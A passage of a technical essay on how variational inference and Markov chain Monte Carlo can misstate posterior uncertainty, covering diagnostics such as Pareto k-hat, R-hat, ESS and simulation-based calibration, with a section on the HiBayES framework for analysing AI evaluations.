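If the variables are the loads on two supports of a platform, the sum is the total load and the difference is the imbalance. An engineer using the fit would dismiss the risk of overload and overestimate the risk of tilting by a factor of about 11.

*Partially factorized variational inference for high-dimensional mixed models* (2023) proposes measuring an approximation by its worst case, the smallest ratio of fitted to exact variance over all weighted sums of the variables. In this example, the plain sum has the smallest ratio, 0.1. Checking the variables one at a time would have given 0.19.

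With more variables, the divergence is an even poorer guide to the error in the variances. Margossian and Saul considered n variables that all have the same correlation with each other. As n grows, the divergence per variable tends to zero, but each fitted variance tends to the true variance multiplied by one minus the correlation. With 100 variables and a correlation of 0.9, the total divergence is 2.9 nats, or 0.03 per variable, compared with 0.42 per variable for the pair. Each fitted variance is ten times too small, compared with about five times for the pair. In Margossian and Saul's experiments on non-Gaussian posteriors, variances shrank on average but not in every component.

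### No factorised fit can match everything

Using a different divergence would change which errors occur but would not eliminate them. In *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2025) proved that if the exact posterior has any correlations, a factorised approximation can match at most one of three measures of uncertainty: the marginal variances, the marginal precisions or the generalised variance. The marginal precisions are the diagonal entries of the precision matrix, which for a Gaussian show how tightly each variable is determined once all the others are known. The generalised variance is the determinant of the covariance matrix and describes the overall volume of the distribution.

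The reason is short. When variables are uncorrelated, the determinant equals the product of the variances, and each precision is one over the corresponding variance. Any correlation makes the determinant smaller than that product and makes at least one precision larger than one over the variance. A factorised fit has to obey the equalities that the posterior breaks, so getting one measure right forces errors in the other two. For the pair with correlation 0.9, the options are these:

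| Distribution | Variance of each | Precision of each | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1 | 5.26 | 0.19 |
| Fit that matches variances | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fit that matches precisions | 0.19 | 5.26 | 0.036 |
| Fit that matches the determinant | 0.44 | 2.29 | 0.19 |

The theorem holds however the fit is chosen, and it does not require Gaussian distributions. For Gaussians, Margossian and colleagues also worked out how the fit depends on the objective. Minimising KL(q‖p) matches the precisions, minimising KL(p‖q) matches the variances, and minimising a Rényi divergence somewhere between the two matches the determinant. An objective that compares the slopes of the log densities can instead drive the fitted variances to zero or to infinity.

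The fit that matches variances is better for an analyst who cares about each variable separately, because it gets the 1.35-in-1,000 tail right. But the probability that both variables exceed 3 is about 600 in a million under the exact posterior and 1.8 in a million under this fit, which is more than 300 times too low. No factorised fit of this kind is adequate when the dangerous event is a joint failure.

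### Predictions can be too uncertain

Mean-field fits have a reputation for overconfidence because they tend to shrink variances. The difference between the two loads is an exception, and such exceptions are common in prediction.

A regression might predict an output from two inputs, each multiplied by an unknown weight. If the two inputs are equal in every training example, the data determine the sum of the weights but not how it is divided between them. A higher value for one weight then implies a lower value for the other, so their posterior correlation is negative. At a correlation of −0.9, the sum has a variance of 0.20 under the exact posterior and 0.38 under the fit. The prediction for a new example with equal inputs depends only on this sum, so the fit overstates the prediction's uncertainty.

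Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, proved that in every linear regression with Gaussian noise of known size and the same prior variance for each weight, the mean-field predictive variance, averaged over the training inputs, is at least as large as the exact one. The training data determine the weights most precisely in the directions where the inputs vary most, and mean-field fits are least able to represent that precision. They also proved that the ratio of fitted to exact variance, averaged over the principal axes of the posterior, is always 1. In the two-variable example the ratios are 0.1 and 1.9. With many dimensions, slight underestimates along most axes can be balanced by a very large overestimate along one.

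Suppose the prior variance is 1 in every direction and the inputs all lie along one diagonal, where the data reduce the exact variance to 0.01. With two weights, the fitted variance in that direction is 0.02. With 1,024 weights it is 0.91, almost as wide as the prior. Odgers and colleagues proved that the fitted variance approaches the prior variance as the number of weights grows, and they saw it increase similarly when they enlarged a small Bayesian neural network.

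They then tested a common remedy, multiplying the fitted variances by a "temperature", on several standard regression datasets. On data like the training data, the temperature that best reproduced the exact predictions was below 1, meaning the original fit was too uncertain. Data from outside the training distribution always needed a higher temperature, often above 1, meaning the fit was too confident, so no single temperature works for both. A developer who checked such a model only on familiar inputs would find its predictions cautious, and could reasonably but wrongly expect the same on unfamiliar ones.

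### A small divergence with large errors

Even if the missing log evidence were known, the resulting KL divergence would not show whether the fit was accurate. Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019), in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, constructed single-variable examples where the divergence is small but commonly reported summaries are arbitrarily wrong. In one family, the divergence stays below 0.9 while the error in the mean grows to any number of posterior standard deviations. For comparison, they note that divergences between 1 and nearly 500 easily arise in practice.

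Their example for variances uses a standard Gaussian to approximate a posterior that is a Student t-distribution, which has heavier tails. As the t-distribution's degrees of freedom fall towards two, its variance grows without limit, but KL(q‖p) stays below 0.12. At two degrees of freedom, the probability of exceeding 6 is 1.3% under the posterior and one in a billion under the Gaussian. This difference adds little to KL(q‖p) because q almost never draws a value that large.

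### The Pareto k-hat diagnostic

Yao and colleagues proposed checking the fit itself using importance weights. Each draw z from q has weight p(z, x)/q(z), which can be computed without the normalising constant. The weights are similar if q covers the posterior well, but a few draws near the edge of q have very large weights if q misses part of the posterior's tail.

The procedure is as follows:

1. Run variational inference, take S draws from q and compute their weights.
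2. Select the largest weights, numbering S/5 or 3√S, whichever is smaller. For 10,000 draws this is 300.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the selected weights. Its estimated shape parameter is k-hat.

The tail of the weights gets heavier as k increases. Moments of the weights are finite only up to order 1/k, so the variance is infinite when k exceeds 0.5. Yao and colleagues consider q close to the posterior when k-hat is below 0.5, and imperfect but usable when it is between 0.5 and 0.7. In both cases they recommend smoothing the largest weights and then reweighting the draws to reduce the remaining error. Above 0.7, reweighting needs an impractical number of draws, so they advise changing the approximation or switching to Markov chain Monte Carlo.

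For two Gaussian variables, the exact k equals the correlation. The example with correlation 0.9 has k = 0.9 and fails the test, although its ELBO showed no sign of a problem. But the thresholds suit means and variances better than rare events. At a correlation of 0.65, k is 0.65 and the fit counts as usable, yet it gives a given variable a 39 in a million probability of exceeding 3, when the exact figure is 1,350 in a million. Reweighting would correct this given enough draws, but a sample of 10,000 has a two-in-three chance of containing no value above 3, in which case the corrected estimate is zero.

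In Yao and colleagues' examples, the diagnostic detects several kinds of failure. In one, a logistic regression, they raised the correlation between the inputs from 0 to 0.99. The approximation got worse, but its score on predicting new data improved because stronger correlation also made prediction easier. K-hat rose above 0.7 at about the point where the approximation's predictive score began to diverge from the exact posterior's.

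Another example was a standard model of a treatment's effect in eight schools. One parameter controls how much the effects vary between schools, and when it is small, the effects are close together. An independent Gaussian for each parameter cannot represent this funnel shape. K-hat was 1.0, and the fit overstated the uncertainty of all eight effects. Rewriting the model so that each effect was a multiple of the spread parameter removed most of the dependence and lowered k-hat to 0.64. In a cancer classifier with 7,129 features and 72 observations, variational inference took minutes while sampling took hours, but k-hat was 9.8 because the fit had missed one of the two modes in the distribution of some parameters.

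The diagnostic detected that missing mode because the omission also distorted the fit elsewhere. When modes are well separated, there may be no such distortion. Yao and colleagues describe a posterior with 80% of its probability in a narrow peak at 0 and 20% in an identical peak at 3. A Gaussian fitted to the larger peak matches it perfectly, so every draw has the same weight and k is 0, which indicates a perfect fit. If the smaller peak represents the failure, the fit puts the risk at almost zero instead of 20%. Reweighting cannot correct this without draws from the smaller peak. Starting the fit from widely scattered points may find that peak, and so may simulation-based calibration, which repeats the inference on data generated from known parameter values.

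A variational fit can also be a good starting point for reweighting without being a good approximation. In a regression test by Huggins and colleagues, a mean-field fit had a k-hat of 0.34, but its error in the covariance was 0.72, when the covariance itself measured 0.93 on the same scale. Reweighting cut the error to 0.11. The low k-hat therefore justified using the reweighted draws, but was little evidence that the original fit was accurate enough to use.

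Huggins and colleagues suggest bounding the error instead. The ELBO is a lower bound on the log evidence, and a second objective, CUBO, is an upper bound. The gap between them bounds how far the fit can be from the posterior, and from this they derive bounds on the errors in the means and standard deviations. For the rewritten eight-schools model, the bound was valid but very loose, at 15, while the actual errors were 0.14 in the means and 0.03 in the standard deviations.

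In practice CUBO is estimated by averaging squared importance weights over draws from the fit. *Challenges and Opportunities in High-dimensional Variational Inference* (Dhaka, Catalina and colleagues, 2021) showed in simulations that averages of heavy-tailed weights usually come out too low. When k was above 0.7, even a million draws left the estimate well below the true mean. The estimated upper limit can therefore be too low just when the fit is poor, so Huggins and colleagues accept the calculation only if k-hat is at most 0.7. This check also fails to detect the missing mode that k-hat fails to detect.

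### Stopping before the best fit

With large models, the algorithm may not even reach the best fit in its family. These models rely on stochastic optimisation, which estimates the ELBO and its slope from random draws or small batches of data, so the estimates fluctuate from step to step. The usual rule stops the algorithm when the average change in the ELBO is small, but that may mean only that progress is slow compared with the noise.

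Yao and colleagues saw this in a linear regression with 10,000 observations and 100 inputs. With a threshold of 0.00001 for the relative change in the ELBO, k-hat was 0.61. With the software's default of 0.01, the run stopped early and k-hat was 4.4.

*Robust, Accurate Stochastic Optimization for Variational Inference* (Dhaka, Catalina and colleagues, 2020) separated this problem from the choice of family by using regressions whose exact posterior belonged to the family. The best fit was then exactly right, so any error had to come from the optimisation. The standard stopping rule still ended the optimisation too soon, and the error grew with the number of parameters. Tightening the threshold did not reliably fix this, because the noise could then prevent the rule from ever being satisfied.

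Their alternative first checks that the parameters of the fit have stopped drifting and are only fluctuating, then averages them until the estimated error of the average is small. On a dataset of Boston house prices, the standard rule stopped after 2,100 steps with an error of 0.02 in the means and a k-hat of 0.90. The new rule stopped after 5,900 steps, and its averaged fit had an error of 0.001 and a k-hat of 0.06.

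On the original version of the eight-schools model, however, running the optimiser for longer helped little. The new rule ran for 6,200 steps instead of 1,100, but k-hat fell only from 0.98 to 0.78, and the error in the means from 1.9 to 1.8. The family could not represent the funnel, so better optimisation only found the best of a poor set of approximations. *A Framework for Improving the Reliability of Black-box Variational Inference* (Welandawe, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) develops a rule that stops when further computation would not bring the fit much closer to the optimum. This rule also estimates the distance to the best member of the family, so a separate check has to establish how far that member is from the posterior.

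### When the model is the larger problem

People who use variational inference for prediction can reasonably reply that their models are wrong anyway, and that the approximation may be the smaller of the two errors. Wang and Blei (2019) proved a version of this claim in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*. When the model is wrong, the distance between the variational prediction and the exact posterior's prediction, divided by the distance between the exact posterior's prediction and the truth, tends to zero as data accumulate.

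With enough data, both the exact posterior and its approximation concentrate on the single parameter value that brings the model closest to the truth. A distribution concentrated on one point has no correlations, so restricting the approximation to independent factors no longer matters. The model error remains, because no parameter value removes it. In one simulation, Wang and Blei generated documents from 15 topics and fitted a model with 10. With about 200 documents or more, variational inference predicted new text about as well as a much slower sampling method.

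For someone who wants typical predictions from plenty of data, the result is a good reason to spend effort on improving the model. It is less useful for estimating a risk. Suppose a component's average wear has an exact posterior variance of 1/n after n measurements, and a mean-field fit gives 0.19/n. If individual measurements have a variance of 1, the predicted variance of the next one after 10 measurements is 1.100 under the exact posterior and 1.019 under the fit. After 1,000 measurements, the values are 1.0010 and 1.0002, so the predictions become indistinguishable. But however large n becomes, the fit puts the probability that the average itself exceeds a limit three exact standard deviations above its estimate at 3 in a trillion instead of 1.35 in 1,000.

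The theorem also assumes that the optimisation finds the global optimum, and that the number of parameters shared across the data stays fixed as the data grow. The regression with 1,024 weights and informative data in only one direction is far from the large-data limit. A dominant model error is not reassuring either, since even the exact posterior's intervals can be far too narrow or too wide when the model is wrong, as Wang and Blei point out.

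Finally, they measure distance by total variation, which can be tiny even when the estimated probability of a rare failure is wrong by a large factor.

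## Markov chain Monte Carlo: chains that agree and miss a region

Markov chain Monte Carlo does not restrict the answer to a simple family of distributions. A chain that runs long enough reproduces the exact posterior, including its correlations, tails and any separate modes. But for most models, nobody knows how long that takes. Users therefore run several chains and check that they agree, but chains sometimes agree because they have all missed the same region.

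### One Metropolis step

The simplest sampler of this kind is the Metropolis algorithm. At each step it proposes a random change to the current state. If the proposed state has a higher posterior probability, the chain moves there. If it has a lower one, the chain moves with a probability equal to the proposed state's posterior probability divided by the current state's. If the chain doesn't move, it counts the current state again.

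Suppose a chain for the two-pump system is at "both work", and the algorithm proposes switching the main pump to "failed". The weights of the two states (prior probability times the chance of a clean test) are 0.970 and 0.005, so the algorithm accepts the move with probability 0.005/0.970, or about 0.5%. It always accepts the reverse move. The normalising constant cancels in the ratio, so the algorithm doesn't have to compute it.

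Under this rule, if the chain spends time in each state in proportion to its weight, it moves from "both work" to "main pump failed" at a rate proportional to 0.970 × 0.005/0.970 = 0.005, and back at a rate proportional to 0.005 × 1 = 0.005. These flows cancel, so the proportions persist, and a chain that can reach every state approaches them from any starting point. However, this guarantee is for an infinite run. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) note in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* that strong guarantees are rare for a finite run, and that a chain's behaviour in one can be almost arbitrarily bad.

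*MCMC diagnostics and sampling multimodal distributions*, from the University of Helsinki, includes a teaching example in which a chain misses half of the target distribution. The target density is proportional to exp(−64(θ² − 1)²), which has two equal peaks at −1 and 1. The chain started at 1 and ran for 10,000 steps, with proposals typically about 0.1 away. It accepted a healthy 47% of the proposals but never left its starting peak. Its draws averaged 0.997, while the true average is 0 by symmetry. To reach the other peak in such small steps, the chain would have to pass near 0, where the density is about 10^−28 times its value at the peaks.

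### R-hat and effective sample size

A second chain started at −1 would have exposed the problem. The standard way to compare chains is R-hat, which Gelman and Rubin introduced in 1992. Take M chains with N draws each. Let W be the average variance within a chain, and let B be N times the variance of the M chain means. Then

R-hat = √[ ( (N − 1)/N · W + B/N ) / W ].

The numerator estimates the variance of the draws pooled across all chains. If every chain has covered the same distribution, pooling adds no variance and R-hat is close to 1. If the chains are in different places, the pooled variance is larger than W and R-hat rises. Current practice is to split each chain in half and treat the halves as separate chains, so that a steady drift within a chain also raises R-hat.

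Effective sample size (ESS) is the number of independent draws that would estimate a mean as precisely as the correlated draws do:

ESS = MN / (1 + 2 Σ ρ_t),

where ρ_t is the correlation between draws t steps apart. If neighbouring draws have a correlation of 0.9, which fades by the same factor with each further step, the denominator is 19 and 4,000 draws are worth about 210. Dividing the posterior standard deviation by √ESS gives the Monte Carlo standard error, the expected size of the random error in the estimated mean.

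R-hat compares the chains with each other, and ESS compares their precision with that of independent draws. Neither compares the draws with the posterior. Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues point out in *Nested R̂* (2021) that ESS describes chains that have already converged and can be misleading before then, so users should check R-hat first.

### What the older R-hat missed

Vehtari and colleagues showed that the older R-hat can fail to detect plain disagreement between chains. They simulated four chains of 1,000 draws each, altered one of them, and repeated this 1,000 times. In one test, the altered chain had the same mean as the others but a third of their variance, as might happen if it never explored the tails. R-hat stayed well below the usual limit of 1.1 every time, because its between-chain term depends only on the means.

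In the other test, the target was a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite. The researchers shifted one chain by two units, and R-hat again stayed close to 1 because a few extreme draws had made the variance within the chains so large that the shift barely affected it.

Their repaired version works as follows:

1. Pool the draws from all the chains and replace each with its rank r.
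2. Convert the ranks to a Gaussian scale, z = Φ⁻¹((r − 3/8)/(S − 1/4)), where S is the total number of draws and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution. Extreme values can then no longer dominate.
3. Compute R-hat from the z values, with each chain split in half.
4. Replace each original draw with its distance from the pooled median and repeat the calculation. This "folding" turns a difference in spread into a difference in location.
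5. Report the larger of the two results.

Vehtari and colleagues recommend at least four chains, an R-hat below 1.01 and an effective sample size (ESS) above 400. They lowered the R-hat limit from 1.1 because R-hat can fall below 1.1 well before the chains converge. An ESS of 400 allows 50 effective draws for each of the eight half-chains, which they consider the minimum for a reliable R-hat.

They also recommend a separate ESS for the tails, the smaller of the ESS values for the 5% and 95% quantiles. A failure with a probability of 0.1% lies far beyond both quantiles. For such an event, a user can record a one for each draw in which it occurs and a zero for every other draw, then compute the ESS of that series. If every entry is zero, the calculation gives no information.

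### Four chains and one missed region

Suppose the posterior of some quantity has 95% of its probability in a bell curve around 0 and 5% in another bell curve far away, where the system fails. No chain can cross between them in a feasible run. Each of four chains starts at a random point and has a 90% chance of settling in the region around 0. The table gives the possible outcomes, with R-hat computed in its repaired form.

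| Chains in the failure region | Chance of this outcome | Estimated probability of failure | R-hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 0% | about 1 |
| 1 | 29.2% | 25% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4.9% | 50% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 75% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 100% | about 1 |

In about two cases out of three (0.9⁴ = 0.656), all four chains agree and the estimated probability of failure is zero. Running them longer doesn't change this. The ESS is also high, because each chain moves freely within the main region. With 4,000 independent draws and no failures, an analyst could say with 95% confidence that the failure probability was below 0.075%, but the true probability is 67 times that bound. HEASARC, a NASA astronomy archive, documents a tool that automatically prints "OK" or a warning after each run, and these four chains would meet its limits for R-hat (1.01) and ESS (400).

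Even when R-hat detects the problem, the estimate is never 5%, because the share of chains in the failure region depends on where they started, not on the region's probability. With a thousand separately started chains, at least one would almost certainly reach the region, but pooling their draws would give an estimate of about 10%.

If each chain independently has a 90% chance of settling in the main region, it takes 29 chains to reduce the chance of missing the other region to below 5%. If each has a 99% chance, it takes 299. The analyst does not know the probability for each chain in advance and cannot estimate it from chains that have all ended in the same place.

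### Why no checklist certifies convergence

If chains disagree, at least one of them has not sampled the whole posterior. Chains that agree may all have sampled it, or they may share an error. *MCMC Can See Can't See* (Matsui Smola, 2026) expresses this as an identity. The average squared distance of the chains from the posterior equals the squared distance of their average from the posterior plus the average squared distance of the chains from that average. R-hat is sensitive only to the last term. An ensemble of trained models can share an error in the same way.

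Matsui Smola ran four chains on a target with two equally probable regions, starting all of them in the same one. After 20,000 steps each, they had missed half the distribution. Over 30 repetitions, the largest R-hat was 1.0023 and the smallest ESS was 4,858.

More checks would not solve the problem. Suppose a quantity takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with probability 1/3 each, and the only check is whether the average is correct. Probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 pass because they also give an average of 0. Checking the variance as well would reveal the error, but with four possible values, some other incorrect set of probabilities matches both the mean and the variance. For m checks on averages, Matsui Smola divides the posterior into m + 2 regions and shifts probability between them. The checks impose m conditions, and keeping the total probability at 1 imposes one more. With m + 2 amounts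 to choose, some nonzero shift always satisfies all m + 1 conditions.

The proof then constructs a chain that starts from the shifted distribution. At each step, with a fixed probability, the chain jumps to a fresh draw from the posterior; otherwise it stays where it is. It converges in the limit, but at every finite time its distribution is wrong and all m averages are exactly right. Checking a finite list of averages therefore cannot certify convergence, even if the user knows the correct value of each one. The starting distribution is contrived, but the trapped chains in the experiment show that ordinary samplers can produce the same kind of failure.

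Extra assumptions allow an upper limit on the remaining error. Matsui Smola derives one that stays valid however often the user inspects the chains. It requires an independently justified limit on how far the starting distribution was from the posterior, and a reference sample with a known error. A chain cannot serve as the reference just because it passed the diagnostics. The experiments with this limit used independent draws from the posterior, which most users of Markov chains do not have.

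A large ESS is also less informative when the chains have missed a region. In the example with four chains, the estimated failure probability is wrong by 0.05, a squared error of 0.0025. An average of n independent draws has an expected squared error of 0.0475/n, which equals 0.0025 when n is 19. The chains therefore estimate the failure probability about as accurately as 19 independent draws would, even if the reported ESS is in the thousands. Couplings and Stein discrepancies are meant to measure distance from the posterior more directly than agreement between chains does.

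### Diagnosing convergence is computationally hard

Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010), in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, proved that, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, no efficient diagnostic works on every chain, even if it can examine the sampler's code as well as its draws.

In their setting, the diagnostic takes as input a description of the circuit that computes the chain's next state from its current state and some random bits. The user wants to stop at time t. The diagnostic must output "yes" if the chain's total variation distance from its long-run distribution is below 1/4 − δ by time t, and "no" if the distance is above 1/4 + δ at time ct, for some constant c of at least 1. In all other cases, either output is acceptable. In two of the three versions of the problem, the diagnostic also receives a correct upper limit, t_max,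 on the time the chain needs to converge from any starting point, and the diagnostic's running time may grow polynomially with t_max.

| What the diagnostic must judge | Hardness |
|---|---|
| Convergence from a given starting state, with t_max known | SZK-hard: at least as hard as telling whether two programs have nearly identical or very different output distributions |
| Convergence from the worst starting state, with t_max known | coNP-hard: at least as hard as confirming that a logical formula has no solution |
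| Convergence from the worst starting state, with no limit on the time needed | PSPACE-complete: as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory |

The results with a known t_max require it to be sufficiently larger than ct, since otherwise the limit would settle the question.

The proof of coNP-hardness uses a simple random walk that can get stuck for a long time. Each state assigns true or false to each of a formula's n variables. At a state that doesn't satisfy the formula, the walk stays put half the time and otherwise flips one variable at random. At a state that satisfies it, the walk leaves with probability only 1/(n^(d−1) + 1) at each step, where d is a constant. With 100 variables and d = 4, that is about once in a million steps. If the formula has no solution, the walk converges within a few hundred steps from any start. If it has one, a walk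 that starts there is still far from converged after hundreds of thousands of steps. A diagnostic that could distinguish these cases would therefore determine whether the formula has a solution.

For a given starting state, the proof uses two programs that each produce random outputs. The chain starts by storing an output of the first program, and occasionally replaces it with a new output from one of the two programs, chosen at random. The chain converges after one step if both programs have the same output distribution, but convergence takes many steps if their outputs never overlap.

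These results, like the hardness results for inference itself, apply to the worst case. In the random walk, the trap has a negligible share of the long-run probability, so a walk that starts elsewhere gives good estimates. Mathematicians have proved useful upper bounds on the convergence time of some chains, but Bhatnagar and colleagues observe that most applications have no such bound, and that where one exists it is often too loose to use.

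### Funnels and divergent transitions

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a widely used sampler, provides a warning that does not depend on comparing chains. It treats the negative logarithm of the posterior density as a landscape and proposes new states by simulating, in small steps, a frictionless ball rolling across it. The ball's total energy should stay constant. Where the landscape curves too sharply for the step size, the simulated energy moves far from its starting value and the software reports a divergent transition.

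The eight-schools model has such a region at the narrow end of its funnel, where the spread parameter is small. Stan's *Visual MCMC diagnostics* reports 124 divergent transitions for this model, even with a more cautious setting than the default. Vehtari and colleagues found that the divergences clustered at small values of the spread parameter, whose ESS was 67 in the centre of the distribution and 82 in the tails. They concluded that the chains were probably missing a substantial amount of probability at these small values, which would bias the estimates.

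The same rewriting of the model that helped variational inference also removed every divergence and brought R-hat and ESS within the recommended limits. But a divergence can occur only where a simulated trajectory goes. In the missed-region example, no trajectory gets near the failure region, so there would be no warning.

### Tempering

Parallel tempering tries to move chains between regions. It runs several chains at once on flattened versions of the target, π(θ)^β, with β between 0 and 1. A chain with a low β crosses valleys easily. From time to time, the algorithm proposes that two neighbouring chains exchange their states, and accepts with probability

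min{ 1, exp[ (β_i − β_j)(log π(θ_j) − log π(θ_i)) ] }.

Through a series of exchanges, a state from the far side of a valley can reach the chain with β = 1, which samples the real target.

In the Helsinki example, five chains used values of β from 0.001 to 1. At β = 0.001, the density midway between the peaks is 94% of its peak value, so the valley has almost vanished. The chain at β = 1 visited both peaks, and its draws averaged −0.08, compared with 0.997 for the single chain. An average of −0.08 means the β = 1 chain spent about 54% of its time at one peak and 46% at the other.

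The method is less reliable when the failure region occupies a tiny part of a large space, because a flattened chain still has to reach the region by chance, and flattening lowers the density of a narrow peak relative to the space around it. Gu, Lakatos and Hamis (2026), in *The MCMC convergence graph*, note that even sophisticated samplers can leave well-separated modes unexplored.

### Thousands of short chains

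Graphics processors can run thousands of chains almost as fast as one, so users can run many chains and take only a few draws from each. Ordinary R-hat then raises false alarms. If each chain contributes ten independent draws from the exact posterior, the chain means still vary by chance, and R-hat is about √1.1, or 1.05. Adding more chains does not bring it below the 1.01 threshold.

Margossian and colleagues explain this by splitting the variance of a chain's mean into two parts. The nonstationary variance comes from differences between starting points and vanishes as the chains converge. The persistent variance comes from the randomness of a finite sample and shrinks only with more draws. Their nested R-hat separates the two with "superchains", groups of chains that start at the same point and then run independently. Averaging over a superchain of 100 chains reduces the persistent variance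 by a factor of 100 and leaves the nonstationary variance unchanged. In the example with ten draws per chain, nested R-hat would be below 1.001.

The number of distinct starting points matters more than the number of chains. A thousand chains grouped into four superchains have only four starting points. If chains that share a starting point all settle in the same region, the thousand chains miss the failure region 66% of the time, just as four single chains do.

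### Grouping chains by region

A high R-hat can mean either that the chains have settled in different regions or that they are all exploring badly. Gu and colleagues compute R-hat for every pair of chains and link two chains in a graph if their R-hat is below a threshold, 1.05 by default. Chains in the same region form a connected group. A chain with no links may have found a region that no other chain found, or it may be stuck.

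In the missed-region example with eight chains, at least two chains settle in the failure region and appear as a group 19% of the time. Exactly one does 38% of the time, and the user then has to work out whether that chain found a real region or is faulty. In the remaining 43% of cases, all eight chains form one group. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that a single group is consistent with either full exploration or exploration of only one mode. The size of a group does not show how probable its region is, so a user who finds both regions still has to weight them.

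### HiBayES and the evaluation of AI models

AI safety researchers use Markov chain sampling to analyze model evaluations. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. The framework fits hierarchical models, in which results from one test affect the estimates for related tests, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark slightly lowers the estimate for another. This helps when each test is expensive and there are fewer than 20 results per evaluation.

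HiBayES reports a posterior mean and a 95% interval for each quantity, and compares alternative statistical models by how well they should predict new data. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an estimated success rate of 47% on coding tasks (interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning tasks (83% to 85%). Evaluators can compare such an interval with a danger threshold. If the threshold is 25% and an AI model scores 24.9% with no stated uncertainty, they cannot tell whether its true success rate is above the threshold.

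By default, the framework runs four chains with a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, discards 2,000 warm-up draws from each and keeps 2,000 to 4,000. HiBayES's *Checkers*, a page of the software's documentation, lists these checks on the fitted model:

| Check | Passes if |
|---|---|
| R-hat | every value is below 1.01 |
| ESS, centre and tails | every value is above 1,000 |
| Divergent transitions | there are none |
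| Bayesian fraction of missing information, which is low when the sampler moves poorly between energy levels | at least 0.20 in every chain |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | every Pareto k is below 0.7 |
| Plot of the model's predictions against the data | the user approves it |

These requirements are stricter than those of Vehtari and colleagues, and they probably suit the models well. In a basic hierarchical regression on pass-or-fail results, the posterior of the effects has a single peak once the spread parameters are fixed, so the chains are unlikely to miss a distant region. A funnel is the more common problem, and the divergence check can detect it. The posterior over a neural network's weights is far less regular.

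The checks are less adequate for claims about small probabilities than for a 95% interval, which needs much less precision in the tails. Suppose the posterior probability that a model's success rate exceeds a danger threshold is 0.1%. With an ESS of 1,000 for that event, the standard error is also 0.1 percentage points, and the sample may easily contain no draws above the threshold.

Other evaluators accept a result only if it passes similar checks. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) required acceptable R-hat, ESS and divergence counts in its analysis of an AI system's agreement with human readers. One simulated replication still failed after a retry, and the study reported a summary based on the other 99. For simpler evaluations, *Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses a model whose posterior means and intervals have exact formulas, so there is no chain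 to check.

Luettgau and colleagues also give an example in which the choice of model matters more than the sampler. On GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, most tasks had success rates of 0 or 1 across repeated attempts. A standard binomial model assumes much less variation between tasks. A model that gave each task its own success rate was expected to predict new data better. Chains for the binomial model could still have agreed perfectly, and R-hat and ESS do not test whether a model fits the data.

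Interpreting the intervals, the final step, can also create false confidence. Luettgau and colleagues treat two AI models as equivalent if one model's interval lies inside the other's. That conclusion does not follow when there is little data. A model tested on a handful of tasks might have an interval from 10% to 90%, which would contain the intervals of both a much weaker and a much stronger model.

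## Tests of accuracy, and what each can miss

R-hat compares chains with each other, and a stopping rule compares an algorithm's current output with its earlier output. To test accuracy, users need some information about the exact answer, which they normally cannot compute. They can simulate data from known parameters, check a property that only the exact posterior has, or shrink the problem until a computer can enumerate it. All of these methods take the model as given, so none detects model error. They differ in which approximation errors they detect, and several can fail to detect that the approximation missed a failure region.

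### Simulation-based calibration

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, proposed a test for any method that produces draws from a posterior:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set from the model with that value.
3. Run the inference method on the simulated data and take L draws from its output.
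4. Count how many of those draws lie below the value from step 1. This count is the value's rank, between 0 and L.
5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the inference is exact, every rank is equally likely. Drawing a parameter and then data gives the same distribution of pairs as drawing data first and then a parameter from the exact posterior given those data. The value from step 1 is therefore an exact posterior draw, like the L values it is ranked against.

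Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, give a simple example of an overconfident method. The unknown has a standard Gaussian prior, the measurement noise is also Gaussian, and they deliberately made the posterior's standard deviation three times too small. The true value is then often above or below nearly all the draws, so ranks cluster at both ends of the histogram. The lowest and highest tenths of the ranks each contain 33% of the simulations, while the two middle tenths contain about 3% each. Exact inference would put 10% in every tenth. The reported 95% intervals contain the true value only 49% of the time.

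This U shape indicates overconfidence. An upside-down U indicates intervals that are too wide, and a slope indicates estimates that are too high or too low. Talts and colleagues warn that correlated draws also pile up ranks at the ends, so users of Markov chains should first thin the chain by keeping only draws far enough apart to be nearly independent.

The simulations can also be used to correct the posteriors. Cai and colleagues divided each true value's distance from the reported mean by the reported standard deviation. Under exact inference these ratios have a standard deviation of 1, but here it was 3.08. Widening the posteriors by that factor raised the coverage of the 95% intervals to 95.1%. One factor was enough because only the width was wrong. Widening would not give the right probability to a separate region that the sampler had never visited.

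The test can still detect such a region even when all the chains agree. Suppose every simulated data set leads to a posterior with 95% of its probability around 0 and 5% in a distant failure region at higher values, and the sampler never reaches the failure region. In 5% of the simulations, the true value lies in the failure region, above every draw. With 99 draws per simulation, the true value ranks above all the draws 1% of the time under exact inference, but 5.95% of the time with this sampler. In 1,000 simulations, that is about 60 cases instead of 10.

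Errors further out in the tail take more computation to detect. To test a limit that the true value should exceed once in 1,000 simulations, the user needs at least 999 draws per simulation and enough simulations for such rare cases to occur.

### Passing with the wrong posterior

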